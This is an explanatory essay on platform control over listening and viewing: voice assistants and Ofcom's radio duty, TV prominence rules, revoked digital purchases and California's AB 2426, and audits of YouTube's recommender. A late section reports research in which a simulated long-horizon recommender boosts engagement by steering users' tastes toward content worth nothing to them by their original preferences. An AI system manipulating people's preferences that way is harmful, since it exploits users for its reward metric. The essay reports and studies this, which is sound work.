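In its draft, Ofcom expects assistants to identify stations even when a command is unclear. They could use the listener's location, earlier requests and alternative names for a station, or ask what the listener meant.

If two registered stations were called Harbour Radio, in Whitby, and Harbour FM, in Plymouth, a listener in Whitby might tell a speaker to "play Harbour". The listener's location would suggest Harbour Radio. But if the listener had moved from Plymouth and had asked for Harbour FM by its full name most mornings since, those requests would suggest Harbour FM. RadioToday's account of the draft does not rank these two kinds of evidence. The assistant would seem to be following the code if it played Harbour FM because of the earlier requests, or if it asked which station the listener wanted.

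Asking is safer here because the clues conflict. Asking every morning would be a nuisance, but the assistant shouldn't need to ask again after one clear reply. If it guesses from past behaviour instead and picks the wrong station, and the listener is too busy to correct it, it may record the mistake as a preference.

Once the assistant has settled on Harbour FM, it should use Radioplayer if the station has chosen that route, unless the listener has set a different preference. It may announce the station and Radioplayer by name, and then it must start the stream, with no advertisement first unless Harbour FM has agreed to one. The announcement would help a listener catch a wrong guess, but section 362BI only permits it, so an assistant could start the wrong station without naming it.

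"Play Harbour" might also be a request for an album. The clues in the draft help an assistant choose between stations, but help less in deciding whether the listener wants the radio at all. The statute is also limited, because it protects a listener's ability to select a particular station. If someone asked for "some local radio", a company could argue that the listener hadn't selected a station and that it was free to choose one.

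Voice assistants handled general requests badly in MTM's tests. Requests such as "radio" or "local news" most often opened the smart speaker's own music or news player, partly because users could not make a radio app the default. Requests for local radio worked only when the tester was more specific, for example by asking for "BBC Scotland".

### How often assistants get it wrong

The evidence on how often voice assistants play the wrong station comes from surveys and small tests, not from counts of requests. MTM surveyed 424 people who used voice commands to listen to radio stations, and 38 per cent said they had had difficulty getting the radio content they wanted. About 7 per cent said it happened all the time. The question was broad enough to include trouble setting up an app, as well as requests that produced the wrong station or none. It also asked whether people had ever had difficulty,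 so the 38 per cent includes people who had difficulty only once and is not the share of requests that fail.

The device tests suggest that a station's size affects how well smart speakers handle requests for it. Speakers reliably recognised requests for stations from the BBC and the large commercial groups. They mostly played smaller stations through TuneIn, and sometimes failed to recognise the request correctly. The tests took place in 2022, so they provide little evidence of how well Alexa+ or Gemini understands the name of a community station.

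Radiocentre says that some voice requests go to the wrong place or nowhere, but gives no figure. Broadcasters would struggle to produce one because, according to Radiocentre, Google and Apple give them virtually no data and Amazon gives them a limited amount. A station's own streaming records don't include the people who asked for it and got something else. Ofcom could settle this by measuring how many requests for each station end with that station playing. Until somebody does, the case for the law rests mainly on the power of three companies over a growing share of listening, and only weakly on evidence of how well they handle requests.

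### Why radio and not songs

Section 362BI covers online streams of broadcast radio, but not songs, podcasts or stations that exist only online. It doesn't help a listener whose speaker plays Bill Haley instead of Elvis Presley under Amazon's shuffle rule, or someone who asks for a BBC podcast and hears a different podcast.

Broadcasters can reply that the duty still covers a great deal of listening. Radiocentre cites audience research in which live radio made up 72 per cent of audio listening on smart speakers. The government justifies the duty by the "public value" of British broadcast radio, and Radiocentre points to the more than 10,000 news bulletins that commercial stations broadcast each week.

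Whether it makes sense for the law to cover only radio depends on its purpose. If the aim were to let people hear what they ask for, stopping at radio would be arbitrary, because Radiocentre's complaint about single results applies equally to songs. The limit is reasonable if the aim is to keep licensed stations within reach as listening moves online, but listeners then gain control over speakers only where their interests match those of the stations. The text of section 362BI fits this second aim better. It lets stations choose the route and approve the advertisements, but the section itself gives listeners no procedure for complaining if they hear the wrong station.

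A station already offers its live stream to the public, so an assistant can play it without a further subscription, whereas a song may need a licence or a more expensive plan, as Prime members have found. A duty to play any song on request would therefore amount to a duty to supply it. The Media Act doesn't require an assistant to announce that it is about to play a different song from the one requested.

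The UK government's *Radio over voice assistant platforms*, an assessment of the policy's likely effects, expected platforms to spend £24,600 in total on familiarising themselves with the radio legislation, and stations to spend £59,000. Ofcom's expected costs were much larger, at £3.2 million to £3.4 million for setting up the system and £1.6 million to £1.8 million a year for monitoring and enforcement. Amazon, Google and Apple also lose the chance to charge stations or sell advertising around their streams, but the £24,600 does not include such effects on revenue, which the assessment treats separately.

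### The place of public service apps on television

Connected televisions raise a different problem. Many viewers turn on a set without a programme in mind, so what they watch depends largely on the home screen. Roseveare (2026) explains in *Ofcom consults to ensure PSB prominence on CTVs* that public service broadcasters find it harder to reach audiences as viewing moves online. Parliament responded by giving them prominence, a visible place on the screen regardless of the television maker's preference.

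Ofcom identified 15 television platforms with more than 700,000 active users, according to CMS's *The Media Act 2024*. Ian Murray, the media minister, told MPs in *Television Selection Services and Electronic Programme Guides* (2026) that he had laid the regulations designating these services before Parliament on 19 May 2026. The regulations came into force on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications released final report to the Secretary of State*.

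Under the new rules, the platforms must carry BBC iPlayer and the other public service apps that Ofcom designates, and make them prominent. The duty also covers the public service programmes and channels inside those apps. Ofcom's *Prominence and accessibility on connected TV platforms* (2026) announced the final code of practice on 26 November 2026. The code recommends how platforms can give each app, its programmes and its channels "an appropriate degree of prominence" across their menus. Separate guidance covers the agreements that platforms and broadcasters must reach.

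According to Wiggin's *Prominence and accessibility on connected TV platforms*, Ofcom's January draft recommended putting the designated apps among the first nine tiles of an app menu, where viewers would see them at once. It also recommended giving public service programmes at least as much prominence as others, and placing public service channels first where viewers can watch live channels. Ofcom says it broadly kept its proposals but made some changes, so the numbers and wording in the final version may differ.

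The code also increases control more directly by requiring platforms to make their menus accessible to disabled viewers. The draft recommended spoken guidance, larger menus and high-contrast settings. Spoken guidance may give a blind viewer more control than any change in the order of the apps.

CMS reports that technology companies complained the draft was too prescriptive in some parts and very ambiguous in others. Both complaints can be fair. A rule about nine tiles leaves a designer little room, while a platform operator that recommends thousands of programmes may not know whether it has given an ITV drama "no lesser prominence" than a Netflix one. Ofcom says it made many of its later changes to clarify how the code applies in practice.

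A more basic objection is that prominence rules replace the platform's choice with the state's. Parliament decided that certain broadcasters deserve space near the front of the menu, so a viewer who never watches the BBC will still find iPlayer there. The platform might otherwise have given that space to another service or filled it based on what the viewer watches.

The objection is right about who decides, but it can make the alternative sound more neutral than it is. Without the rule, the television's maker picks the order, and it may favour its own channels or a streaming company that pays for a good position, so no version of the home screen simply reflects what viewers want. The rule is also only a slight inconvenience to a viewer who ignores iPlayer, since it blocks nothing and other apps stay a few clicks away. The disadvantage could be greater in recommendations of individual programmes,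 where giving public service shows more space may push down something that would have suited the viewer better. The effect on viewers depends largely on whether they can rearrange the screen afterwards.

### A right to change the layout

Article 20 of the European Media Freedom Act, a European Union law adopted in 2024, gives users the right to easily change the configuration, including the default settings, of any device or interface that controls access to media services, so that it suits their interests. Companies that make, develop or import such products must build in a way to do this. Most of the Act has applied since August 2025, but Article 20 applies only from 8 May 2027.

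The British television code would put iPlayer near the front for everyone. Article 20 would let a viewer in Dublin move any service to the front, whether it is the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ or a small film service unknown to regulators, without favouring any service itself. It covers devices that manage access to programmes, with or without a screen, so its wording is wide enough to include speakers. But it gives users a right to change settings, not a right to have each request fulfilled, so it does not duplicate the British radio duty.

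A right to rearrange the screen only helps people who use it. In MTM's survey, only 24 per cent of people who listened to radio by voice command had created a shortcut or custom setting for it, and 73 per cent had not. Some of those who hadn't may have been happy with the speaker as it was. Even with this right, most screens will probably stay in the order the manufacturer chose, and commercial deals over that order will probably keep most of their value. Broadcasters want prominence rules because they reach people who never open a settings menu.

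The two approaches can work together. Article 20 allows national rules that give prominence to services of general interest, so an EU country can require a public broadcaster's app to start near the front and still let viewers move it. This answers much of the objection to state-chosen prominence, because the state would set only the starting order. Article 20 does not apply in Britain, which has left the European Union, but a manufacturer that lets viewers reorder apps on its EU televisions may find it easier to do the same on its British ones.

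## Bought books and programmes that were taken back

Viewers who can arrange the apps on their television in any order may still lose a film they bought through one of them. Amazon deleted two novels from customers' e-readers in 2009, and since 2022 Sony has told PlayStation owners three times that they would lose films or programmes they had paid for. This is the strongest form of blocking, because the customer has already chosen the item, paid for it and perhaps used it for years.

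### Amazon's deletion of *1984*

In early June 2009 Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old in Michigan, paid 99 cents for George Orwell's *1984* on his Kindle, Amazon's e-reader. He needed it for a summer reading assignment, according to Ebner's *Student Excuse #765* (2009). The company that had put the book on Amazon's site had no right to sell it. In mid-July Amazon deleted it and Orwell's *Animal Farm* from customers' devices without notifying them of the error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to pay $150,000 over Kindle eating Orwell* (2009). The deletion affected fewer than 2,000 Kindles. Amazon credited the purchase price to customers' accounts, according to FindLaw.

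The credit didn't cover everything Gawronski had lost. The notes he had made in the book for his schoolwork survived in a separate file, but they no longer referred to any passage. His complaint, excerpted in the Los Angeles Times' *Highlights from the ‘1984’ lawsuit against Amazon* (2009), gives the example of a note reading "remember this paragraph for your thesis", which is useless without the paragraph. The other plaintiff, Bruguier, had written to Amazon asking to keep the book.

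Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, apologised and called the company's solution "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles". His apology did not settle whether Amazon had been entitled to delete the books. Under the Kindle agreement, customers licensed books rather than owned them, and Amazon reserved rights to alter the service. But lawyers argued that the agreement did not clearly allow Amazon to delete a book it had already sold, according to InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000*.

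The two sides filed a settlement on 25 September 2009. *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009) reports that Amazon promised it "will not remotely delete or modify" works on Kindles. It could still delete a book if a court or regulator ordered it to, if the file contained malicious code that threatened customers, or if the customer agreed or their payment failed. Customers could have *1984* back with their notes restored, or take $30 instead, according to eWeek. Amazon also paid $150,000 to Gawronski's lawyers, who were to give a portion to charity.

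### Sony's withdrawn notice

Sony stopped selling and renting films and television programmes through its PlayStation Store on 31 August 2021. It said at the time that customers would keep access to what they had bought, according to The FPS Review. A year later, it removed films distributed by the French company StudioCanal from the libraries of buyers in Germany and Austria. Sony cited its "evolving licensing agreements" and did not mention refunds, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Sony removing purchased Studio Canal content from PlayStation libraries*.

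In December 2023 Sony emailed customers about programmes from Discovery, the American television company. From 31 December they would no longer be able to watch any "previously purchased Discovery content", according to the email quoted in TechRadar's *PlayStation will soon remove Discovery content from your library*. The notice covered 1,318 titles that customers had bought outright, and Sony apparently would not refund them, according to What Hi-Fi?'s *Sony is set to remove over a thousand purchased TV shows*.

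Sony then withdrew the notice, saying it had updated the licences with Warner Bros, which had merged with Discovery, so that customers would keep their programmes "for at least the next 30 months". Neowin's *PlayStation Store users won't lose their Discovery TV shows they bought* calculated that this guaranteed access until 30 June 2026. Sony promised nothing after that date. Some later accounts, including Techdirt's *Sony Deletes A Bunch More Movies From The Accounts Of People* (2026), wrongly treat the 2023 removal as having gone ahead.

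In the summer of 2026 Sony told British customers that on 1 September they would lose 551 StudioCanal films and series they had bought, including *Terminator 2* and *Mulholland Drive*. It offered no refund and no way to move them to another device, according to Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation is removing over 500 movies from UK customers' accounts*. Sony had closed its film store in 2021, so everyone affected had paid at least five years earlier.

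### How a purchase can end

A customer who presses "buy" usually gets a licence, which is permission to use a work under certain conditions. The store records the licence on the customer's account. When the customer plays a film, the app typically checks with the store's server that the account includes it, and the server then streams the film or unlocks a downloaded copy.

The store needs a separate licence from the studio to supply the film. When that licence ends, the store may lose the right to keep supplying the film, even to people who have already bought it. It then removes the film from their libraries, which its terms with customers usually allow. Films bought on Amazon's Prime Video can disappear in the same way, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon accused of misleading consumers into believing they truly own movies* (2025).

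Amazon removed *1984* because the seller had never had the rights to it, not because an agreement had expired. The book was already stored on customers' Kindles, and Amazon used its connection to the devices to delete it. A copy on a customer's own device is therefore safe only if the seller can neither delete it nor refuse to unlock it.

A shop that sells a disc hands over a physical copy, which will still play even if the shop's contract with the studio ends the next day. If the shop recalls the disc, perhaps because it is counterfeit, it has to ask customers to return it and cannot take it from the homes of those who don't. David Andino made this comparison when he sued Apple over the "buy" and "rent" buttons in its film and music stores, and a federal judge allowed the case to proceed in 2021, according to *Apple lawsuit over ‘buy’ and ‘rent’ labels for digital content can continue*.

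Unlike discs, digital purchases don't scratch, and a customer who replaces a broken console can usually get them back. But a buyer can lose a digital film if two companies fail to renew a contract the buyer has never seen, whereas the owner of a disc only risks damaging or losing it.

### California's law on the word "buy"

California responded with AB 2426, a law covering digital films, music, books and games that has been in force since 1 January 2025. Sellers may not offer these with the words "buy" or "purchase", or any other term that a reasonable person would take to mean unrestricted ownership, unless they explain the licence in one of the two ways set out in *California Business and Professions Code Section 17500.6* (2024).

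| | Acknowledgement by the customer | Statement by the seller |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer does | Confirms the terms at each purchase | Nothing beyond the purchase itself |
| That the purchase is a licence | Included | Included, in plain language |
| Restrictions on the licence | A complete list | A link to the full terms |
| That the seller can revoke access if it loses the rights | Included, where it applies | Not required in the statement itself |

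Either way, the seller must keep this information separate from the other terms of the sale. A statement must also stand out, for example through larger type or a contrasting colour. But a seller that uses a statement can put the most important fact, that the film may disappear, only on the linked page. Many customers who read that they are buying "a licence" will not realise that it can end.

The law exempts subscriptions, free items and anything the seller can't revoke, including items it offers for permanent offline download at the time of purchase. Breaking the law can be a misdemeanour and lead to civil penalties, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Becomes First State to Pass Law Targeting Advertising of Digital Media* (2024). The law does not require sellers to keep purchases available or to refund buyers when they disappear, so Sony could have given the required notice for every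 Discovery programme and still removed them all without refunds.

### Lawsuits over digital purchases

Customers were already suing under older consumer laws. The plaintiffs in *In re Amazon Prime Video Litigation* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, argued that they had paid too much because Amazon claimed to sell them videos that it only licensed. Judge Ricardo Martinez dismissed the claims for unjust enrichment under Washington law and let the rest continue. Because the alleged harm is the overpayment, this argument can work even for a customer who can still watch every film they bought.

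Lisa Reingold sued Amazon under the new law on 21 August 2025. She had paid $17.79 on Prime Video for a volume of the children's series *Bella and the Bulldogs*, believing she would own it, according to Agraz's *Amazon Faces Class Action Over Ownership of Prime Video Purchases* (2025). Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case that November, arguing that buying a digital film is not like owning a DVD. Reingold replied in January 2026 that the fine print had not told shoppers clearly enough that they could lose access. Law360's *Reingold v. Amazon.com Services LLC* listed no ruling as of May 2026.

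Apple has won a similar case over books. A lawsuit filed in April 2025 accused it of leading customers to think they were buying ebooks permanently when it was selling them revocable licences, according to MacRumors' *Apple Hit With $5 Billion Class Action Lawsuit Over eBooks Availability* (2025). Judge Noël Wise ruled for Apple in July 2026, as MediaPost's *Apple Defeats Suit Over Ebook 'Sales'* (2026) reported.

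Customers have also sued games companies. One sued the retailer GameStop in January 2026, relying on a more aggressive interpretation of the law, under which more kinds of checkout would break it, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Class Actions Under California’s Digital Goods Disclosure Law Reach Video Games*. Four Californians sued Sony in 2026 over the "Buy Now" button in the PlayStation Store, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Sony PlayStation digital game ownership lawsuit* (2026).

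Sony's better defence is that its checkout page tells customers they are buying a licence and links to the terms. Techdirt's *Sony Tells Courts Any ‘Reasonable Customer’ Knows Digital Purchases Are Actually Licenses* (2026) is generally scathing about the company but concludes that this probably complies with the law. If the court agrees, Sony will have met its legal obligation without giving up any of its power to withdraw games.

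Sony also argued that no reasonable customer believes they own a digital game. One plaintiff bought *Resident Evil Requiem* on 14 February 2026 and another on 25 February, which Sony said would have been impossible if the first buyer had owned the game. This confuses owning a copy with owning the work. Two people can each own a paperback of *1984* without owning the copyright. The argument is also poorly timed, because Sony plans to stop making game discs from 2027, and discs are the obvious alternative for customers who want a copy to keep.

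### Whether platforms have a choice

Sony defended itself in 2023 by saying that it did not own the rights to the programmes it had sold. That is true, and a store that kept streaming films after its licence ended could face a copyright claim from the studio. It is harder to explain why the licence allowed Sony to sell programmes that it might later have to take back.

Sony could have insisted on terms that let earlier buyers keep their programmes after sales ended. Discovery agreed to such terms, though only for 30 months and only after Sony had announced the removal. StudioCanal may have refused similar terms, or it may have asked for more than Sony was willing to pay, in which case Sony made a commercial decision to let its customers bear the loss.

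Nintendo closed the online stores for two of its consoles in 2023 but still let customers download games they had bought, according to BGR's *PlayStation Is Deleting Purchased Shows From User Libraries, And People Are Furious*. Nintendo's case is only partly comparable to Sony's, because Nintendo owns many of its games and Sony was selling other companies' programmes.

Amazon had a stronger excuse under copyright law in 2009, because it had sold books from a company with no right to them. It had to stop selling them, but it is less clear that it had to delete the copies on people's Kindles. Amazon later promised not to delete books this way again without a court order or one of a few other reasons. It probably would not have agreed to that if it believed copyright law required immediate deletion. Amazon also restored the book and its notes under the settlement, so it could have offered a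 lawful replacement from the start.

Licensing can explain why a company removes a film, but neither copyright nor an expired licence prevents it from refunding buyers. Amazon refunded the Orwell books. Microsoft gave refunds when it withdrew its ebooks, and Google refunded games when it closed Stadia, according to Chipp.in. Sony offered no refunds in its three notices.

### Warnings, refunds, downloads and continued access

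Suppose a viewer in Leeds paid £8 for a film in 2019 and the store withdraws it in 2026. A clearer warning might have persuaded the viewer to buy the disc instead, so AB 2426 is useful for films sold on disc. If there is no disc and every store sells on the same terms, the viewer can only accept the risk or go without the film.

A refund would return the £8, but that may be less than a replacement costs, and no refund could restore a student's notes. A store could also object that the viewer has had seven years' use of the film. But refunds would also give the store a reason to keep films available. If it owed £8 to each of 20,000 customers, withdrawing the film would cost it £160,000, so it would have a reason to spend up to that amount on keeping it. Without refunds, the store has much less reason to pay the studio.

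A permanent download protects the viewer even if the store closes, as long as the file opens without checking a server. California encourages this by exempting such downloads from its disclosure rules. But the viewer would have to save the file before the store removes the title, and then keep it safe. Studios may also refuse to allow such downloads, because a file that works on any device is easy to copy.

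A legal duty to keep purchases available would come closest to giving buyers the security of a disc, but a law that applied only to stores could not force a studio to renew its licence years later. The law would have to apply at the time of sale, letting a store say "buy" only if its agreement with the studio protected existing customers' access after the store stopped selling the title. The exceptions in the Kindle settlement, such as court orders and malicious code, would be a sensible starting point for exceptions to this duty. Because the duty could not keep a bankrupt company's servers running, stores would also need to provide a download or a refund if they closed.

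Such a rule would probably make some films more expensive and leave others available only to rent, but those drawbacks seem worth accepting to make the word "buy" accurate. A store without lasting rights to a film could still offer it for a fixed period, with the end date next to the price.

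## What YouTube's recommendations do to viewing

YouTube mostly influences viewing by ranking videos for people who haven't yet decided what to watch, whereas a store that withdraws a film overrides a choice the viewer has already made. YouTube ranks videos on its homepage and in the "Up next" list beside each video, and with autoplay on, the next video starts by itself. YouTube wrote in 2021 that recommendations account for more viewing than searches or channel subscriptions do.

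### From clicks to satisfaction

YouTube started building its recommender in 2008, when its homepage still favoured the most popular videos. By 2011 it was ranking videos by clicks and views, so a click counted as a success even if the video wasn't what the viewer wanted. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who looks for highlights of a Wimbledon match and clicks on one video after another, but finds people in their bedrooms talking about the match.

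When YouTube added watch time in 2012, views immediately fell by 20 per cent. The few seconds the tennis fan spent on each wrong video count for little in a system that measures minutes. According to Tubefilter (2017), YouTube's engineers described in a 2016 paper a recommender that used a viewer's history to select videos and ranked them by how long the viewer was likely to watch.

People also spend time on videos they later regret, so YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts their viewing time as "valued watchtime" only if they give the video four or five. Like other platforms, YouTube trains a model to predict the ratings of viewers who didn't give one. It checks the model against real ratings it has held back, but the 2021 account gives no figure for the model's accuracy.

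YouTube now says on a help page that its recommender aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". YouTube's *Recommendations* lists satisfaction surveys among the recommender's signals, alongside viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes and subscriptions.

YouTube closely links satisfaction with repeat visits. An employee quoted in Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work* said the company maximises long-term satisfaction "so viewers keep coming back to YouTube". But someone who finds a clear video on mending a tap may be delighted and have no reason to return for weeks, so a system that rewards return visits would undervalue that video.

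### Whether recommendations lead viewers or follow them

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She argued that whatever people were interested in, it recommended something more extreme. The next year YouTube began to demote "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. YouTube says this cut the time Americans spent watching borderline videos it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to by 70 per cent. The main audits cover YouTube after that change, so they can't show whether Tufekci was right in 2018.

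Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, used a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers run accounts with scripted behaviour and record what the service shows them. Each of their 100,000 accounts watched 100 videos of one political leaning, for 30 seconds each. To measure a video's leaning, the researchers found people who had tweeted it and counted how many prominent figures on the left (*L*) and right (*R*) those people followed:

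slant = (*R* − *L*) / (*R* + *L*)

If they followed 30 figures on the right and 10 on the left, the video's slant would be +0.5, on a scale from −1 to +1.

YouTube gave these accounts more of what they had watched. The first video on the homepage was very left-wing 58 per cent of the time for very left-wing accounts, and very right-wing 65.5 per cent of the time for very right-wing ones. Each account then followed the "Up next" suggestion up to 20 times in a row. The videos that matched an account's politics became only slightly more extreme, moving from −0.75 to −0.79 on the far left and from +0.77 to +0.79 on the far right.

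Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. The share of such recommendations rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, and about 36 per cent of accounts received at least one. No account had watched those channels in training, so YouTube had introduced them.

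Audits disagree about whether YouTube favours one side. Haroon and colleagues found a tilt to the right, but *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023), which used six political personas, found a tilt to the left. A tilt could come from which videos researchers choose to train their accounts on or from how they score the results.

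Scripted accounts also click on whatever comes next, which few people do. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compared such accounts with the histories of real viewers. Four bots first watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three took their next 60 from YouTube's recommendations. One chose the top video in the sidebar each time, another a random video from the sidebar, and the third a random video from the homepage.

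The researchers did this with 125 histories from a panel of American desktop users, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right news. They then calculated, for each person:

preference = partisanship of the person's own viewing − partisanship of the bot's viewing

On average, people watched more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have delivered, whichever of the three kinds of bot they were compared with. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. For the bot that always took the top suggestion, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003. Thirty such videos would widen it by 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation on the study's partisanship scale.

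In a second experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to the history of a moderate viewer. After about 30 more videos, their sidebar looked like a moderate's, but a few far-right videos still appeared on the homepage after 90. Starting with 120 far-right videos instead of 30 slowed the change on the homepage but made no difference to the sidebar.

The two audits suggest that YouTube's recommendations mostly reflect viewers' existing preferences. Partisans are offered many videos from their own side, but fewer than the most partisan viewers choose for themselves. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect. That assumes that what people watched shows what they wanted independently of YouTube. But the 125 people had chosen many of their videos from YouTube's own recommendations, perhaps after years of using them. The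 experiment compares choosing among recommendations with accepting whatever is recommended, and bots cannot show what the same people would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations.

### Effects on opinions

Recommendations may change what people watch without changing what they think. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested for both effects in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using a website they had built to look like YouTube. Participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a list of four real YouTube videos. Some participants got balanced lists, with two videos from each side. The others got slanted lists, in which three of the four videos agreed with the one they had just watched.

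The researchers recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments and analysed 6,044 people in the three that worked this way. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Slanted lists changed what people chose, raising the share of liberal videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowering it by 12 points among conservatives. Even from the balanced lists, participants chose videos from their own side more often than they would have by picking at random.

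Opinions hardly changed. Slanted lists had a detectable effect on views about the policy in only two cases, both in the third experiment. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose their videos and watched a sequence that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The increasingly extreme sequences had no detectable effect compared with the constant ones.

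The experiments were sensitive enough to find modest effects. Each of the first three could reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04 from the slanted lists. In some comparisons of a conservative starting video with a liberal one, moderates shifted by two or three times that much. A slanted list is therefore unlikely to radicalise most people in one sitting.

Smaller effects could still go undetected and add up. If each session moved someone by 0.01 and the effect lasted, 20 sessions would move them by 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale. The researchers surveyed people immediately after the videos, so they couldn't tell whether an effect would last or wear off by the next morning. Large effects on a few people could also be hard to see in the average. If one viewer in a hundred moved halfway across the scale, the average would change by only 0.005.

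The experiments also left out changes that happen on YouTube over time. The recommendations did not adapt to each viewer's history, and the stock of videos stayed fixed, whereas creators on YouTube make more of the kinds of videos that get recommended. The topics, gun control and the minimum wage, were also familiar, and people may be easier to persuade about subjects they have never considered.

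Liu, Hu and colleagues also describe an experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges made viewing more balanced but had no detectable effect on attitudes. Researchers have run longer experiments on Facebook and X feeds. For YouTube, the evidence that recommendations influence viewing is much stronger than the evidence that they influence opinions.

### Changing what viewers want

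A recommender could also change people's tastes, and may have an incentive to if it is rewarded for long-term engagement. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more videos cater to them or because people who hold them watch more. A system can therefore raise engagement by shifting viewers toward those preferences, as well as by finding videos that suit the preferences they already have.

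Suppose a recommender picks videos over two evenings for a viewer who prefers cooking videos to celebrity gossip. On the first evening, the viewer would watch cooking for 6 minutes or gossip for 4. But watching gossip that evening would give them a taste for it, so they would watch it for 10 minutes on the second. Watching cooking would not change their tastes.

| Shown on both evenings | First evening | Second evening | Total | Total judged by the viewer's original tastes |
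|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12 | 12 |
| Gossip | 4 minutes | 10 minutes | 14 | 8 |

A recommender that maximises only the first evening's viewing shows cooking that evening, because cooking gets 6 minutes and gossip gets 4. A recommender that maximises total viewing over both evenings shows gossip, losing 2 minutes on the first evening to gain 4 on the second. Nobody at the company has to intend this, because the system can learn from earlier viewers that gossip tends to lead to longer viewing later.

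The numbers would be the same if the viewer had learned to love jazz, and few people would call that manipulation. Carroll and colleagues therefore don't try to define a bad change of taste. They choose some changes they consider fairly safe and treat large departures from those as suspect. One standard is the user's starting preferences, which they admit is crude because people's tastes change anyway. Another is how preferences would develop if recommendations were random. This is an odd stand-in for how tastes develop naturally, but it removes the recommender's influence over the direction in which they change.

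They tested this on simulated users. Each user has preferences *u* and picks an item *x* from a list. Engagement is *u* · *x*, which is higher when the item better matches the preferences. Users then shift their preferences towards what they expect to see, as someone whose feed is full of football might find it convenient to like football.

The long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 on engagement, and the short-sighted one scored 5.71. Measured by users' starting preferences, the long-horizon system scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The long-horizon system had led people to items worth nothing to them by their original tastes. The short-sighted system pushed preferences in the same direction, though less strongly, so making a recommender short-sighted doesn't stop it from shifting what people prefer.

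Carroll and colleagues then trained a long-horizon recommender to do well on both standards and on engagement. Its score by starting preferences rose to 6.21, but its engagement fell to 5.28. They describe the loss as slight, but it is 30 per cent, which would surely matter to a company that sells advertising.

They set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and wrote that the extent of such influence in real use "has yet to be measured". Parts of the mechanism exist outside simulation. They cited research in which recommendations or other content affected people's moods, beliefs and preferences, and noted that YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the rewards it collects over many steps. None of this shows that a working recommender has raised engagement by changing what its users want.

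The YouTube studies can't settle the question either, because bots have no tastes to change and 23 minutes is a short time to change a person's tastes. YouTube's satisfaction surveys would probably miss the problem too, since a viewer who has come to like gossip may sincerely give it five stars, which would raise valued watchtime. A better test would randomly assign people to short-sighted or long-horizon recommenders for several months and ask them before and after what they want to watch. YouTube could run this test far more easily than any outsider.

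### Autoplay, search and the buttons for unwanted videos

Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American users for *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* and found that autoplay and recommendations mostly weakened their sense of control, while search and playlists supported it. Unlike search and playlists, autoplay continues without a decision from the viewer. In 13 design sessions, when people had something specific in mind, they preferred versions of the app that gave them more control. The study measured how people felt, which may differ from how much control they had.

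YouTube also provides buttons for rejecting recommendations. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022), by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky, tested them with 22,722 volunteers. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, gave the volunteers an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's suggestions. The study randomly assigned each volunteer's button to send YouTube one of four real signals or, for a control group, no signal.

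Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covered 6,147 volunteers who each rejected at least one video between December 2021 and June 2022. Research assistants judged whether later recommendations resembled the rejected videos. Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of similar recommendations. Removing the video from the watch history prevented 29 per cent, "Dislike" 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent. After one volunteer rejected a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week, YouTube kept recommending similar medical horror stories for months.

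In Mozilla's survey, 39.3 per cent of people felt YouTube's controls made no difference to their recommendations, according to DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*. YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, it also said Mozilla's report ignored how its systems work.

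YouTube's reply is partly fair. Mozilla expected one press of a button to stop all similar videos, and acknowledged that this might be asking too much, especially if the volunteer later watched one. But YouTube was also conceding that viewers had no button for excluding a topic. Its worry about echo chambers makes some sense for politics but very little for someone tired of medical horror stories.

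Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a much better result from "Not interested". In August 2022 their bots watched 40 videos on a topic, such as antitheism or right-wing American politics. Each bot then repeatedly rejected the topic using a single method. Pressing "Not interested" whenever the topic appeared on the homepage removed 88 per cent of such videos from the homepage, more than any other method. No method significantly reduced the topic in the recommendations beside videos.

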